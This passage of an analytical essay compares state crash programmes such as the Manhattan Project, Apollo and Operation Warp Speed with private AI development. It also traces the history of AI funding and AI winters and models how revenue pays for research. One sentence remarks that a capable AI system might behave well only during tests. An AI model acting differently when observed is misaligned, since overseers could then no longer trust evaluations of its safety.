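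Companies did most of the building. DuPont, the chemical manufacturer, designed, built and ran the Hanford plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, and it did not want to stay in the bomb business afterwards. The physicists had asked for a reactor with about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers, used to leaving a margin for surprises, added about 500. When the reactor started in September 1944, it soon shut itself down because one product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The operators overcame this by loading the spare channels, without which the Army might have lost many months.

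For the Manhattan Project, the state supplied the money, the priority over other customers and the secrecy. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the Army's role as enabling, because it built and guarded the secret towns while scientists and contractors did the technical work. Pursuing several methods at once was expensive, and by 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Few members of Congress knew what the money was for, and in February 1944 their leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding.

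The Manhattan Project clearly sped up the development of the atomic bomb, which is also the judgement of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). But no company was trying to build one, since only a government would have bought it. The project therefore shows how fast a state can move, but not whether a state moves faster than companies pursuing the same goal.

### Apollo

President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing on 25 May 1961, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years later. Here too the work had started earlier. Since the 1950s, the company Rocketdyne had been developing the huge engine that Apollo's rocket would use.

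NASA did even less of the work itself than the Army had. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a study of the programme's economic effects, reports that NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, while its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 to 376,700. Private companies employed about 90 per cent of the whole workforce in 1965, and universities less than 2 per cent. NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, preferred contracts partly to avoid enlarging the government payroll and partly to strengthen the aerospace industry.

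Congress raised NASA's budget from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it was 4.4 per cent of federal spending, and then began to cut it three years before the first Moon landing. By 1970 NASA's share was 1.9 per cent, and from 1975 it was 1 per cent or less. Some of the early fall came because contractors had finished designing the most expensive hardware. But NASA also stopped ordering new Moon rockets in 1968 and cancelled three planned landings in 1970. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

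A state AI project might face the same problem, since the economic effects of AI may come years after the first demonstration. A government that mainly wanted to beat China to a milestone might lose interest once it had done so, while companies would only be starting to earn money.

### Operation Warp Speed

The American vaccine programme of 2020 is a mixed case, in which the government paid early and companies developed the product. The Trump administration announced it in May 2020, aiming to have the first of 300 million doses ready by January 2021. Regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

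The government saved time by paying for steps to overlap. Suppose a vaccine trial takes nine months and preparing a factory takes six. A company that waits for good results before preparing the factory needs 15 months, and one that does both at once needs nine. If the factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has a 40 per cent chance of failing, the expected waste is $200 million. That is a lot for one company to risk, but very little for a government when thousands of its citizens are dying each week.

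Officials also backed several kinds of vaccine, as Groves had backed several ways of making bomb material. American regulators authorised two of the six main candidates in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's only in 2022. Sanofi's took much longer than planned, and AstraZeneca's was never authorised in the United States, though other countries used it widely.

Moderna and Pfizer, the two winners of the race for a Covid-19 vaccine, had different arrangements with the American government. Moderna received close to $1 billion for development and about $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no American development money, although its partner BioNTech had a grant from the German government. Pfizer agreed to sell 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. It finished first, which suggests that a guaranteed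 buyer may be enough for a large company. Both firms also benefited from years of work by government scientists on related coronaviruses.

The state did worse at the last step, vaccinating people, which it ran with local governments. Officials had promised 20 million vaccinations by the end of 2020, but about 3 million people had received a dose by then.

### The conditions these successes shared

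The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research on their funding, the threat that prompted them, the clarity of the goal, and who would use the technology. The state of the science when each programme began also seems to have mattered. The table covers all of these conditions except funding, and adds Operation Warp Speed.

| Programme | Test of success | Science at the start | Buyer | Emergency | Time |
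|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A bomb explodes | Chain reaction understood, no bomb material | US Army | World war | 3.5 years |
| Apollo | Astronauts land and return | Working rockets, but far too small | NASA | Soviet lead in space | 8 years |
| Warp Speed | A vaccine prevents disease in a large trial | Virus sequenced, years of related research | US government | Pandemic | 7 months |
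| Energy research after 1973 | No single test | Many technologies, most of them costly | Private customers | Oil shortages that eased in the 1980s | No end point |

Energy research had at least three goals, which sometimes conflicted: a wider range of fuels, products that could compete commercially, and less damage to the environment. A synthetic fuel made from coal could widen the range of fuels but do badly on the other two goals. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large plants that industry would not build alone, and set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, the Reagan administration disliked the programme, and the corporation closed in 1986 after very little fuel had been produced. If the government had been the only customer, as it was for the bomb, the price of oil would have mattered much less.

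The American campaign against cancer began without the basic science it needed. President Nixon asked in 1971 for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom", and Congress passed the National Cancer Act that year. But cancer is many diseases, and in 1971 nobody understood how most of them begin. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising for another 20 years, largely because of smoking. The research produced a great deal of useful biology, but money could not bring a cure sooner when nobody knew how one would work.

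### Whether AI meets those conditions

Calls for a crash programme in AI predate ChatGPT. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, reports that Ron Brachman, who had directed work on cognitive systems at DARPA, thought one was probably necessary. The comparison with the Manhattan Project has since become official language. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026).

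Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She names the Manhattan Project comparison as one of three parts of the analogy that analysts have examined too little, along with safety and the question of who gives the order. She finds some use in the last of these, because an American president can launch nuclear weapons alone and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people, though the harm comes later, when others misuse it. She concludes that the US government needs more time to deal with such threats, whereas Wright and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission use the same history as a reason to hurry.

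The Manhattan Project had a goal that could be checked, since everyone at the New Mexico test could see that the bomb worked. Analysts at CNAS (2025), a defence think tank in Washington, argue that AI has no such end point. They describe it as a long-term effort across society, in which the country with the best models will not necessarily gain the most. The commission's target, AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, would be very hard to check. A project could choose a narrower goal, such as an AI that does a laboratory's research better than its human staff, and measure that reasonably well. Alignment would be harder to check than an explosion, because a capable system might behave well only during tests.

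**Known science.** AI partly meets this condition. Developers know that more compute lowers a model's errors at a fairly regular rate, so building a larger model is now an engineering problem, as enriching uranium was. But nobody can calculate how much compute transformative AI needs, whereas physicists could work out how much uranium a bomb needed from measurements of how neutrons behave. If transformative AI also requires new ideas, a crash programme to build it could resemble the one for cancer more than the one for the bomb.

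The old programmes had one customer, the government, and AI differs from them most in this respect. Hundreds of millions of people and many firms buy or use AI, and Washington is one buyer among them. Zhang, in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, complains that the government is standing in line for technology that it neither controls nor understands. Two experts whom Gibbons quotes add that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a general tool that its users can improve. With its many buyers, AI looks more like energy research. But synthetic fuel could not compete once oil became cheap, while AI models already have large sales. A state project that built AI only for the armed forces would have a single customer but would give up those sales.

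A threat does not have to be real to speed up a programme. The Americans feared a German bomb, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler had decided against a crash effort in June 1942, after his advisers said it would take three or four years and come too late for the war. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered. Fear of China could have the same effect on an American AI project even if China is not trying to build superintelligence. So far that fear has not produced anything like the sense of emergency of 1942 or 1961.

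The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the main difference between the Manhattan Project and the AI boom is who stands to gain. Stopping the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market, as a colleague of his pointed out, but stopping the AI boom might. That risk makes it hard for a government to halt private AI development.

The lesson of Warp Speed also applies only partly to AI. The programme saved time by paying for vaccine factories before trial results were in, which companies would not have done themselves. AI companies already order chips and build data centres long before they know how well the next model will work or sell, and their investors carry the risk. A state could add to this only by paying for something investors will not fund.

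An article in Lawfare argues that the United States should copy Apollo instead of the Manhattan Project, because AI methods have already spread around the world and attempts to keep them secret would fail. It credits Apollo with openness and with innovation across society. The argument about secrecy is sound, but economists who have looked for Apollo's wider benefits have found few.

### What economists have measured

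Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, the published version of their study, compared American counties and industries from 1947 to 1992. Because NASA chose firms that were already good at the work, Kantor and Whalley could not simply check whether places with NASA contracts grew faster. Instead, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify, independently of NASA's choices, which places had the right skills before the space race. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the technologies in those reports and marked the industries in each county that already specialised in them. Then they compared how these industries and others changed after the race began.

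Firms in the favoured places grew by 35 to 50 per cent in employment, capital and output, Kantor said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). Neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties benefited. The growing firms did not become noticeably more productive, and the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output, whereas Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives 60 to 80 cents as the usual range for government spending.

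The 30-cent estimate depends heavily on the method, as the 2023 version of the paper put the figure at $1.60. Both versions found few local technological benefits. The study covers only manufacturing in large urban counties and leaves out NASA's own laboratories and its spending at universities. Comparing counties is also a poor way to find benefits that reached the whole country at once. In the early 1960s, for example, the Air Force's missiles and Apollo's guidance computer used most of the integrated circuits that American firms made. The average price of a circuit fell from about $50 in 1962 to a little over $2 in 1968, which benefited computer makers everywhere.

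Kantor's explanation is that Apollo combined existing ideas and "sped up the development of those ideas", without adding much new knowledge. This is fairly encouraging to supporters of a state project, who want to reach a known goal sooner, but less so if AI still needs discoveries.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the wider effects of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid universities and companies for military research during the Second World War. The agency signed more than 2,000 contracts, worth roughly half a billion dollars at the time, for work that included radar and the mass production of penicillin. Gross and Sampat gathered data on every invention it paid for to see which places and technologies had received the money. They then followed patents, new firms and employment in those places after the agency closed.

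The places that received more of the money became lasting centres of high technology and were still ahead in the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute this to firms and skilled people gathering where others already were. The difference from Apollo may come from what the state bought. Radar research trained engineers in electronics, which almost every later industry could use, while few companies had a use for a lunar lander. AI is at least as general as electronics, so public research on it could have large benefits if the government let people use the results. A secret project would keep most of those benefits from spreading beyond it.

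Neither study measures how many years a programme saved, so the evidence on speed comes from the histories themselves.

### Falcon 9

Rocketry is one of the few fields in which a state agency and a private company have done similar work, so a comparison is possible. SpaceX took four years and seven months to develop its Falcon 9 rocket from scratch and launch it for the first time, in June 2010. This cost just over $300 million, according to a company account published by SpaceNews.

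NASA estimated with its standard cost model that the rocket would have cost $3.98 billion, about 13 times as much, if the agency had developed it in its traditional way. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) shows that the agency soon revised this figure, which people who think governments are slow and wasteful often quote, after its staff visited SpaceX and found mistakes in the data. NASA had, for instance, counted parts of the rocket's structure as electronics and had not allowed for how much SpaceX reused from its earlier rocket, Falcon 1.

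| NASA's estimate | Traditional contract | Commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First, late 2010 | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised, 2011 | $1,383 million | $443 million |

Under the traditional contract, NASA pays a company's costs plus a fee and supervises the work closely. The revised commercial estimate is based on a fixed price and leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs, all of which the traditional estimate includes. Without those items, the traditional estimate falls to about $900 million, twice the commercial one.

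Even that gap comes partly from what NASA's analysts assumed. In the model, they treated a fixed-price team as efficient, with lean management and stable requirements, and a traditional team as less so. The model also had no data from earlier commercial projects, according to another NASA presentation. SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence. It was about a third of the revised traditional estimate once the extra items are removed. SpaceX attributed the savings to its small workforce and to making most parts itself, since it estimated that every dollar paid to a subcontractor ended up costing three to five dollars.

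All of these estimates are of cost, and NASA notes that they do not depend on a schedule, so they cannot show that SpaceX was faster. Later rockets give some indication of relative speed. In 2010 Congress told NASA to build the Space Launch System, a very large rocket, and wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. SpaceX announced Falcon Heavy in 2011 for a launch in about 2013, and it flew in February 2018. The private rocket took about seven years and the public one about twelve, though the public one was larger and both were around five or six years late.

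NASA was also paying for Falcon 9. Zapata's *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements* reports that the agency spent a few hundred million dollars on the part of its cargo programme connected with the rocket. That is roughly what SpaceX says the rocket cost to develop. In December 2008, 18 months before the first launch, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion. Four of the first eight Falcon 9 launches were for NASA, according to a SpaceX statement on SpaceRef. Private control of the design probably saved money, and perhaps time. But the state supplied much of the funding and was the first large customer, so Falcon 9 is a better argument for fixed-price contracts than for leaving the work to investors.

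### Failures that nobody cites

People who want a crash programme choose their examples from the successes. If a quarter of all crash programmes succeeded, and writers mentioned each success nine times as often as each failure, three-quarters of the examples readers met would be successes. Advocates also draw on only a few of the successes. Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, observe that people who want to copy wartime research usually invoke the Manhattan Project, and seldom the agency that ran the rest of the research.

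Some programmes failed despite meeting nearly all the conditions. The Soviet programme to land a cosmonaut on the Moon had the same clear goal as Apollo, similar science, a single customer and the same rivalry. But Soviet leaders committed to it only in 1964, three years after Kennedy, and then divided the money between rival designers. All four launches of the programme's giant N1 rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, but no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s is another example.

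The same bias affects private examples. In 2006, when NASA first paid companies to develop cargo rockets, it chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Kistler could not raise enough money from investors, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007. It offered the unspent funds to other companies and picked Orbital Sciences, whose Antares rocket first flew in 2013.

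## State patience and the AI winters

A crash programme requires a government to spend heavily for a few years, but AI has also needed people to work for decades on methods that nobody could sell. In the late 1950s the US Navy paid for the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise patterns by adjusting the strength of connections between simulated neurons. Today's neural networks descend from it, but they began to clearly outperform other methods only around 2010. In between, funders lost interest in AI several times.

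DARPA, known as ARPA in its early years, provided most of the support for AI in the United States from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council. In the 1960s it reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, the historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). At first it asked for little in return. Project MAC, an MIT programme on shared computers, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

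### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating Russian sentences into English. Its vocabulary was only 250 words and the organisers had picked the sentences in advance, but the Georgetown project's leader predicted useful translation in important fields within three to five years. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded research over the following decade.

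In 1964 the three agencies had the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, to judge the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. Readers could mostly understand the raw output, but it was slow to read and sometimes wrong. The Air Force had people correct its machine's output, and each document took 109 days, compared with 65 days or more for outside contractors. The government also had plenty of human translators. One of its services had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

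The committee estimated total spending at about $20 million. The historian Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American translation research received closer to $12 million or $13 million, because the committee's total included computer equipment and other items. He says the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some 20 years.

ALPAC was less hostile to research than this suggests. It considered that work might be funded either because it was intellectually important or because it would soon save money or meet a practical need. It decided that the agencies had paid for the second reason and judged the work by that standard. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, separately recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for basic research on language with computers. That was more than the agencies had spent on translation in an average year, even by the committee's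 own higher figure.

The agencies had also started to leave before the committee reported. They had been reducing their spending for four or five years, according to a news article in *Science* (Nelson 1967). Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown's director told *Science* that freely usable translation would arrive within four to five years, much the same forecast as in 1954.

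Hutchins accepts that ALPAC was right about the quality of the translations. The researchers relied mainly on dictionaries and hand-written rules. The method that eventually worked came from IBM, which in the late 1980s built a system that learned from millions of sentences in the bilingual record of the Canadian parliament, using far more powerful computers than anyone had in 1966. More money for the old projects would probably not have produced that system much sooner. But keeping a few groups going for another 20 years at $2 million a year would have cost only $40 million, and some of them might have tried statistical methods earlier.

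### Cuts and conditions in the 1970s

The next change had little to do with the quality of AI research. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, many members of Congress thought the military had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment barred the Defense Department from supporting basic research without "direct and apparent" value to a military function. (Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to a law of 1973.) Also in 1969, Lawrence Roberts became head of ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny. The National Research Council finds that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, but the agency now wanted interim reports and tangible results.

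In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review AI research. According to Haigh, the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. Michie hoped to build a general science of machine intelligence, and his team's robot, Freddy, could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Lighthill's 1973 report supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain. It opposed the ambitious work meant to join the two, and especially criticized robotics. British AI research then shrank to a few universities.

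Lighthill's influence in America is less certain. The Defense Department set up its own panel, which raised similar questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, whose mobile robot project, Shakey, had produced lasting methods for planning and machine vision. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher in the United States, said the British report had no effect in that country.

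DARPA's speech programme is the clearest case of a government giving up too early. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of another committee under Pierce, because he wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers reduced the goal to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, from a few speakers in a quiet room. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five.

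Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to this target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years. Popular histories often say DARPA cancelled the contract in 1974, but in the National Research Council's account the programme ran its full term. J.C.R. Licklider, who had twice run ARPA's computing office, thought it had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it". Dragon, another Carnegie Mellon system from the same programme, led to commercial dictation software. DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, after a gap of about eight years.

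### Did the first winter happen?

Haigh argues that the first AI winter, which many histories date from 1974 to 1980, did not take place. His main evidence is the growing membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The whole association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

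SIGART's membership is good evidence that people did not abandon AI. It is much weaker evidence about funding, since a person can join a society without having a grant. SIGART's members also included people in other fields who merely thought AI might be relevant to them. Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories, which had depended most on DARPA, may have suffered. The National Research Council's yearly figures for federal spending on AI begin only in 1984, so they cannot show how deep the cuts were.

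SIGART's growth may also reflect a boom in computing as a whole. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. If the increase was steady, the number grew about 2.5-fold every five years, close to the 2.8-fold growth in SIGART's membership in the five years after 1973. AI may therefore have done little more than keep its share of a fast-growing group of students. However, the ACM itself grew much more slowly, which suggests that interest in AI grew faster than computing as a whole.

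How much the cuts delayed AI depends on what was holding it back. If the field mainly needed more people trying ideas, the 1970s were a fairly good decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the team behind AlexNet, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, five years after Lighthill's report. If the field mainly needed experiments on large computers, the cuts did more damage, because few places outside the famous laboratories had such machines.

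### The national programmes of the 1980s

Governments returned to funding AI in the 1980s with much larger sums. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project first, and Britain and the United States responded.

| Programme | Money | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–1992) | About ¥54 billion from the government | Computers that reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language | Working parallel computers for logic programs, with few users |
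| Alvey (Britain, 1983–1988) | £350 million, with about £200 million from the government | A stronger British computing industry, with AI as one of several fields | Closer links between firms and universities, but little commercial gain |
| Strategic Computing (United States, 1983–1993) | About $1 billion | A self-driving Army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle manager for the Navy | Progress in speech recognition and parallel computing, but no vehicle ready for the Army |

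Japan's project received its planned ten years and a short extension, so impatience did not end it. Its designers had bet on special computers for logic programming, in which the machine draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, but commercial processors improved so quickly that these computers lost most of their advantage. The project met many of its engineering goals but had little to offer customers, and the government did not continue it. Another ten years would not have helped much, since people still had to supply the facts and rules.

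The British government treated Alvey as a five-year scheme to help industry catch up. By the time it ended, ministers wanted companies to pay for near-market research themselves. An industry committee had asked for a large successor, but the government agreed only to a small one. AI researchers, who in 1983 had regained much of the funding they lost after the Lighthill report, again had to look for money elsewhere.

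The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake American computing, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for systems that hold knowledge. He specialised in expert systems, programs containing hundreds of rules that engineers had drawn from interviews with human experts. DARPA justified its Strategic Computing programme to Congress by its military uses. According to Haigh, the programme was based on the assumption that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved.

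Federal spending on AI research grew from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and Strategic Computing accounted for about $435 million over those five years. DARPA budgeted all of it as applied research. About 60 per cent of the programme's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors in software or AI were established defence companies. The National Research Council points out that Strategic Computing, unlike Apollo, needed fundamental advances to meet its goals.

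Contractors struggled to meet the most visible milestones. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leaders then turned to supercomputers for problems such as weather modelling. The approach they gave up turned out to be partly right, since DARPA's work at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars. DARPA's AI work also produced DART, a planning system that helped the military move troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. A former DARPA director said DART justified everything the agency had spent on AI, according to a report by the AI researchers' own association.

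The cuts reached basic research too. DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for some of its basic work on AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Speech research did better and continued well into the late 1990s. After the dispute over Harpy, DARPA and its researchers had agreed in advance on how to test systems, and annual evaluations gave managers regular evidence of progress. Critics thought these tests pushed researchers towards the same methods. A patient funder that measures results every year may therefore support a field for longer but get less variety from it.

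### How long companies and investors waited

Companies had less patience for AI than DARPA did in the early years. IBM's Nathaniel Rochester helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and the company then welcomed John McCarthy, another organiser, to its research laboratories. But around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI. IBM continued some work on checkers and chess, while universities relied on military money. The theory of private underinvestment predicts roughly this, since any profits were decades away.

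Many investors entered AI in the 1980s, after the government's programmes had made it fashionable. Start-ups sold expert systems and expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, especially fast. MIT alone produced two companies that made such machines. The National Research Council says that Strategic Computing attracted a tremendous amount of industry investment and venture capital, and that the Lisp-machine business was clearly tied to the programme.

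The Lisp-machine business collapsed in 1987, when customers reasonably switched to cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others that could do the same work. They dropped special-purpose hardware several years before Japan's project ended.

Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. Digital Equipment, a computer maker, said that two of them saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain their rules and the underlying software. Few other companies could afford this. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* also blames the systems' decline on their need for special hardware. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how investors almost completely stopped funding AI start-ups after the crash. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until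 about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

Private investors and DARPA lost interest at about the same time, because both had paid for products and found that the methods were not ready. Private and state funding were not independent sources of support in 1987, because many of the investors had followed the state into the field.

Some companies were much more patient. IBM kept a speech research group from the 1970s onwards, partly because speech recognition would need powerful computers of the kind it sold. The group trained its models on large collections of text, including 100 million words from IBM's antitrust case. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence. In the mid-1980s, Bell Laboratories began using neural networks to read handwritten digits, with examples from the US Postal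 Service. The technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

James and Janet Baker, the founders of Dragon Systems, worked on DARPA's speech programme as students at Carnegie Mellon, then joined IBM in 1975. They left in 1979 because they thought IBM was too slow to sell simpler products, and moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. Their own company, founded in 1982, survived on custom projects, early products and government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. It began selling its general dictation program in 1997, 22 years after the Bakers finished their doctorates. No single funder, public or private, supported them for the whole period.

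Long support can also go to a method that does not work. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as logical rules. A consortium that American companies had formed to compete with Japan funded the project, and a private company took it over in 1994. By 2017 Cyc had 24.5 million rules, and IEEE Spectrum judged that it was still nowhere near general intelligence. Funders in 1990 could not easily have known that neural networks deserved another 20 years of support and Cyc did not.

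### Canada and neural networks

Canada did support neural networks for long enough. Its main science funding agency, NSERC, first funded Hinton's research on them in 1986 and supported his work until 2017. In 1987 he moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on President Reagan's missile defence programme. He also received a fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together researchers from different universities and disciplines.

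Neural networks had by then dropped out of mainstream AI. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown how little a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections could recognise. Hinton and two colleagues helped to answer this in 1986 with backpropagation, which works out how each connection in a multi-layer network contributes to its errors. But other methods often did better on the small datasets then available, and interest fell again in the 1990s.

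In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a programme that Hinton proposed with Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others. Hinton led it for ten years, and its early members included Yann LeCun, who had worked on the Bell Laboratories cheque reader (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The programme cost about $10 million over a decade and paid for meetings and collaboration among people who already had university posts. From 2005 it also ran a summer school for newcomers. The AI part of Strategic Computing had cost almost 90 times as much a year, even before adjusting for inflation.

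Results came quickly once computers and data were good enough. In 2009 Hinton and two students worked with Microsoft on speech recognition, and within months they matched a system that the company had spent more than a decade developing. AlexNet followed in 2012. *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton's slides for a talk about a new Toronto institute, lists government-funded basic research from 1987 to 2017 as the start of the chain that led to these breakthroughs and to one in machine translation at Montreal in 2014.

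NSERC, CIFAR and Hinton all have reasons to emphasise the value of this money. NSERC also funded thousands of other researchers, most of whom did not transform their fields, so its support for Hinton does not show that Canadian officials could identify the right method. They gave modest grants to good researchers and let them choose their own problems. CIFAR's money was only partly public, since foundations, companies and individuals also contribute to its budget. From 1998 to 2001 Hinton worked in London, at a research unit founded by a private charity. Laboratories in New York and Switzerland also kept neural network research going.

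State funding meant that people who understood neural networks were ready when cheap graphics chips arrived, though it probably could not have produced AlexNet many years before those chips. Without such people, companies would have had to rediscover or relearn the methods, which might have delayed deep learning by several years. This kind of patient funding suits a government well because it costs little and does not depend on a promised product. Strategic Computing, by contrast, was a national project with a large budget and a deadline.

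### Dependence on a single funder

Governments and companies both abandoned promising work when results took longer than researchers had predicted. Governments often waited longer, as they did in the 1960s, but their support could end for reasons that had little to do with AI, such as a law about military research or a dispute over one laboratory. DARPA's size made this worse in the United States, because most AI researchers had no other funder as large.

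A field is less likely to lose all its support if it has several funders who decide independently. Suppose that each funder has a one in four chance of abandoning a field in any decade, and may return in the next. A field with one funder has a 42 per cent chance of keeping its support for three decades. With three independent funders, the chance that all of them leave in the same decade is one in 64, and the field has a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least one throughout that time.

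Funders copy one another, as American investors and DARPA did in the 1980s, so having several of them helps less than it would if they decided independently. It helped most where their aims differed. Canada's grant agencies did not need to justify neural networks as weapons or products, and IBM wanted uses for its mainframes. AI funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s while it fell in the United States.

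By the same reasoning, a government that took over frontier AI today might be more patient than investors if revenues stopped growing, but one failed test could stop most of the country's work at once. That risk matters more if transformative AI is decades away, because a project that needs only a few years might finish before its funder lost patience.

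## Revenue and deployment as a source of speed

The AI laboratories that lost their funding in the 1970s and 1980s had sponsors but few customers. The leading AI companies now have sponsors and hundreds of millions of users, and their sales help pay for better models. A government laboratory that sells nothing has to request further funding each year.

### How the loop works

The revenue feedback loop has five steps.

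1. A company releases a model, and customers pay to use it.
2. The company pays for the chips that answer customers' requests. It can spend what remains on research.
3. Investors see sales growing and expect more, so they provide extra money, often many times what the company has earned.
4. The company buys or rents compute with both sums and uses it for experiments and training.
5. The new model does more kinds of work, so existing customers spend more and new ones arrive.

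Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel. He found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. He also notes that competition from free, open models tends to hold prices below what the models are worth to customers, which leaves companies less money for the next cycle.

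### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research this year, including training runs. Each dollar of research brings in *r* dollars of sales next year. After the company has paid for everything except research, a share *m* of those sales remains. Sales alone can then multiply the research budget each year by

growth factor = m × r

If half of sales remain and the company wants to increase its research budget 3.5-fold, matching the recent growth in spending on the largest training runs, it needs $35 billion next year.

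| Sales per research dollar (r) | Growth factor (m × r) | Research that sales can pay for | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 0.75 | $7.5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| $3 | 1.5 | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| $7 | 3.5 | $35 billion | None |

If the growth factor is below 1, research shrinks as soon as investors stop paying. If it is above 1, the loop sustains itself, but the company still needs outside money if its rivals are growing faster. The developer in the second row needs $20 billion from investors next year and $70 billion the year after, because its funding gap grows as fast as its budget.

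If investors refused to invest, that developer's research budget would still grow 1.5-fold a year. With the improvements in chips and algorithms assumed in the first section, its effective compute would grow about 6.7-fold a year instead of nearly 16-fold, so it would reach the 16-fold mark about five months late.

Growth also depends on the length of the cycle. A growth factor of 1.5 per cycle gives 2.25-fold growth a year if each cycle takes six months, so a company that releases models quickly and sells them at once can grow faster from its own sales.

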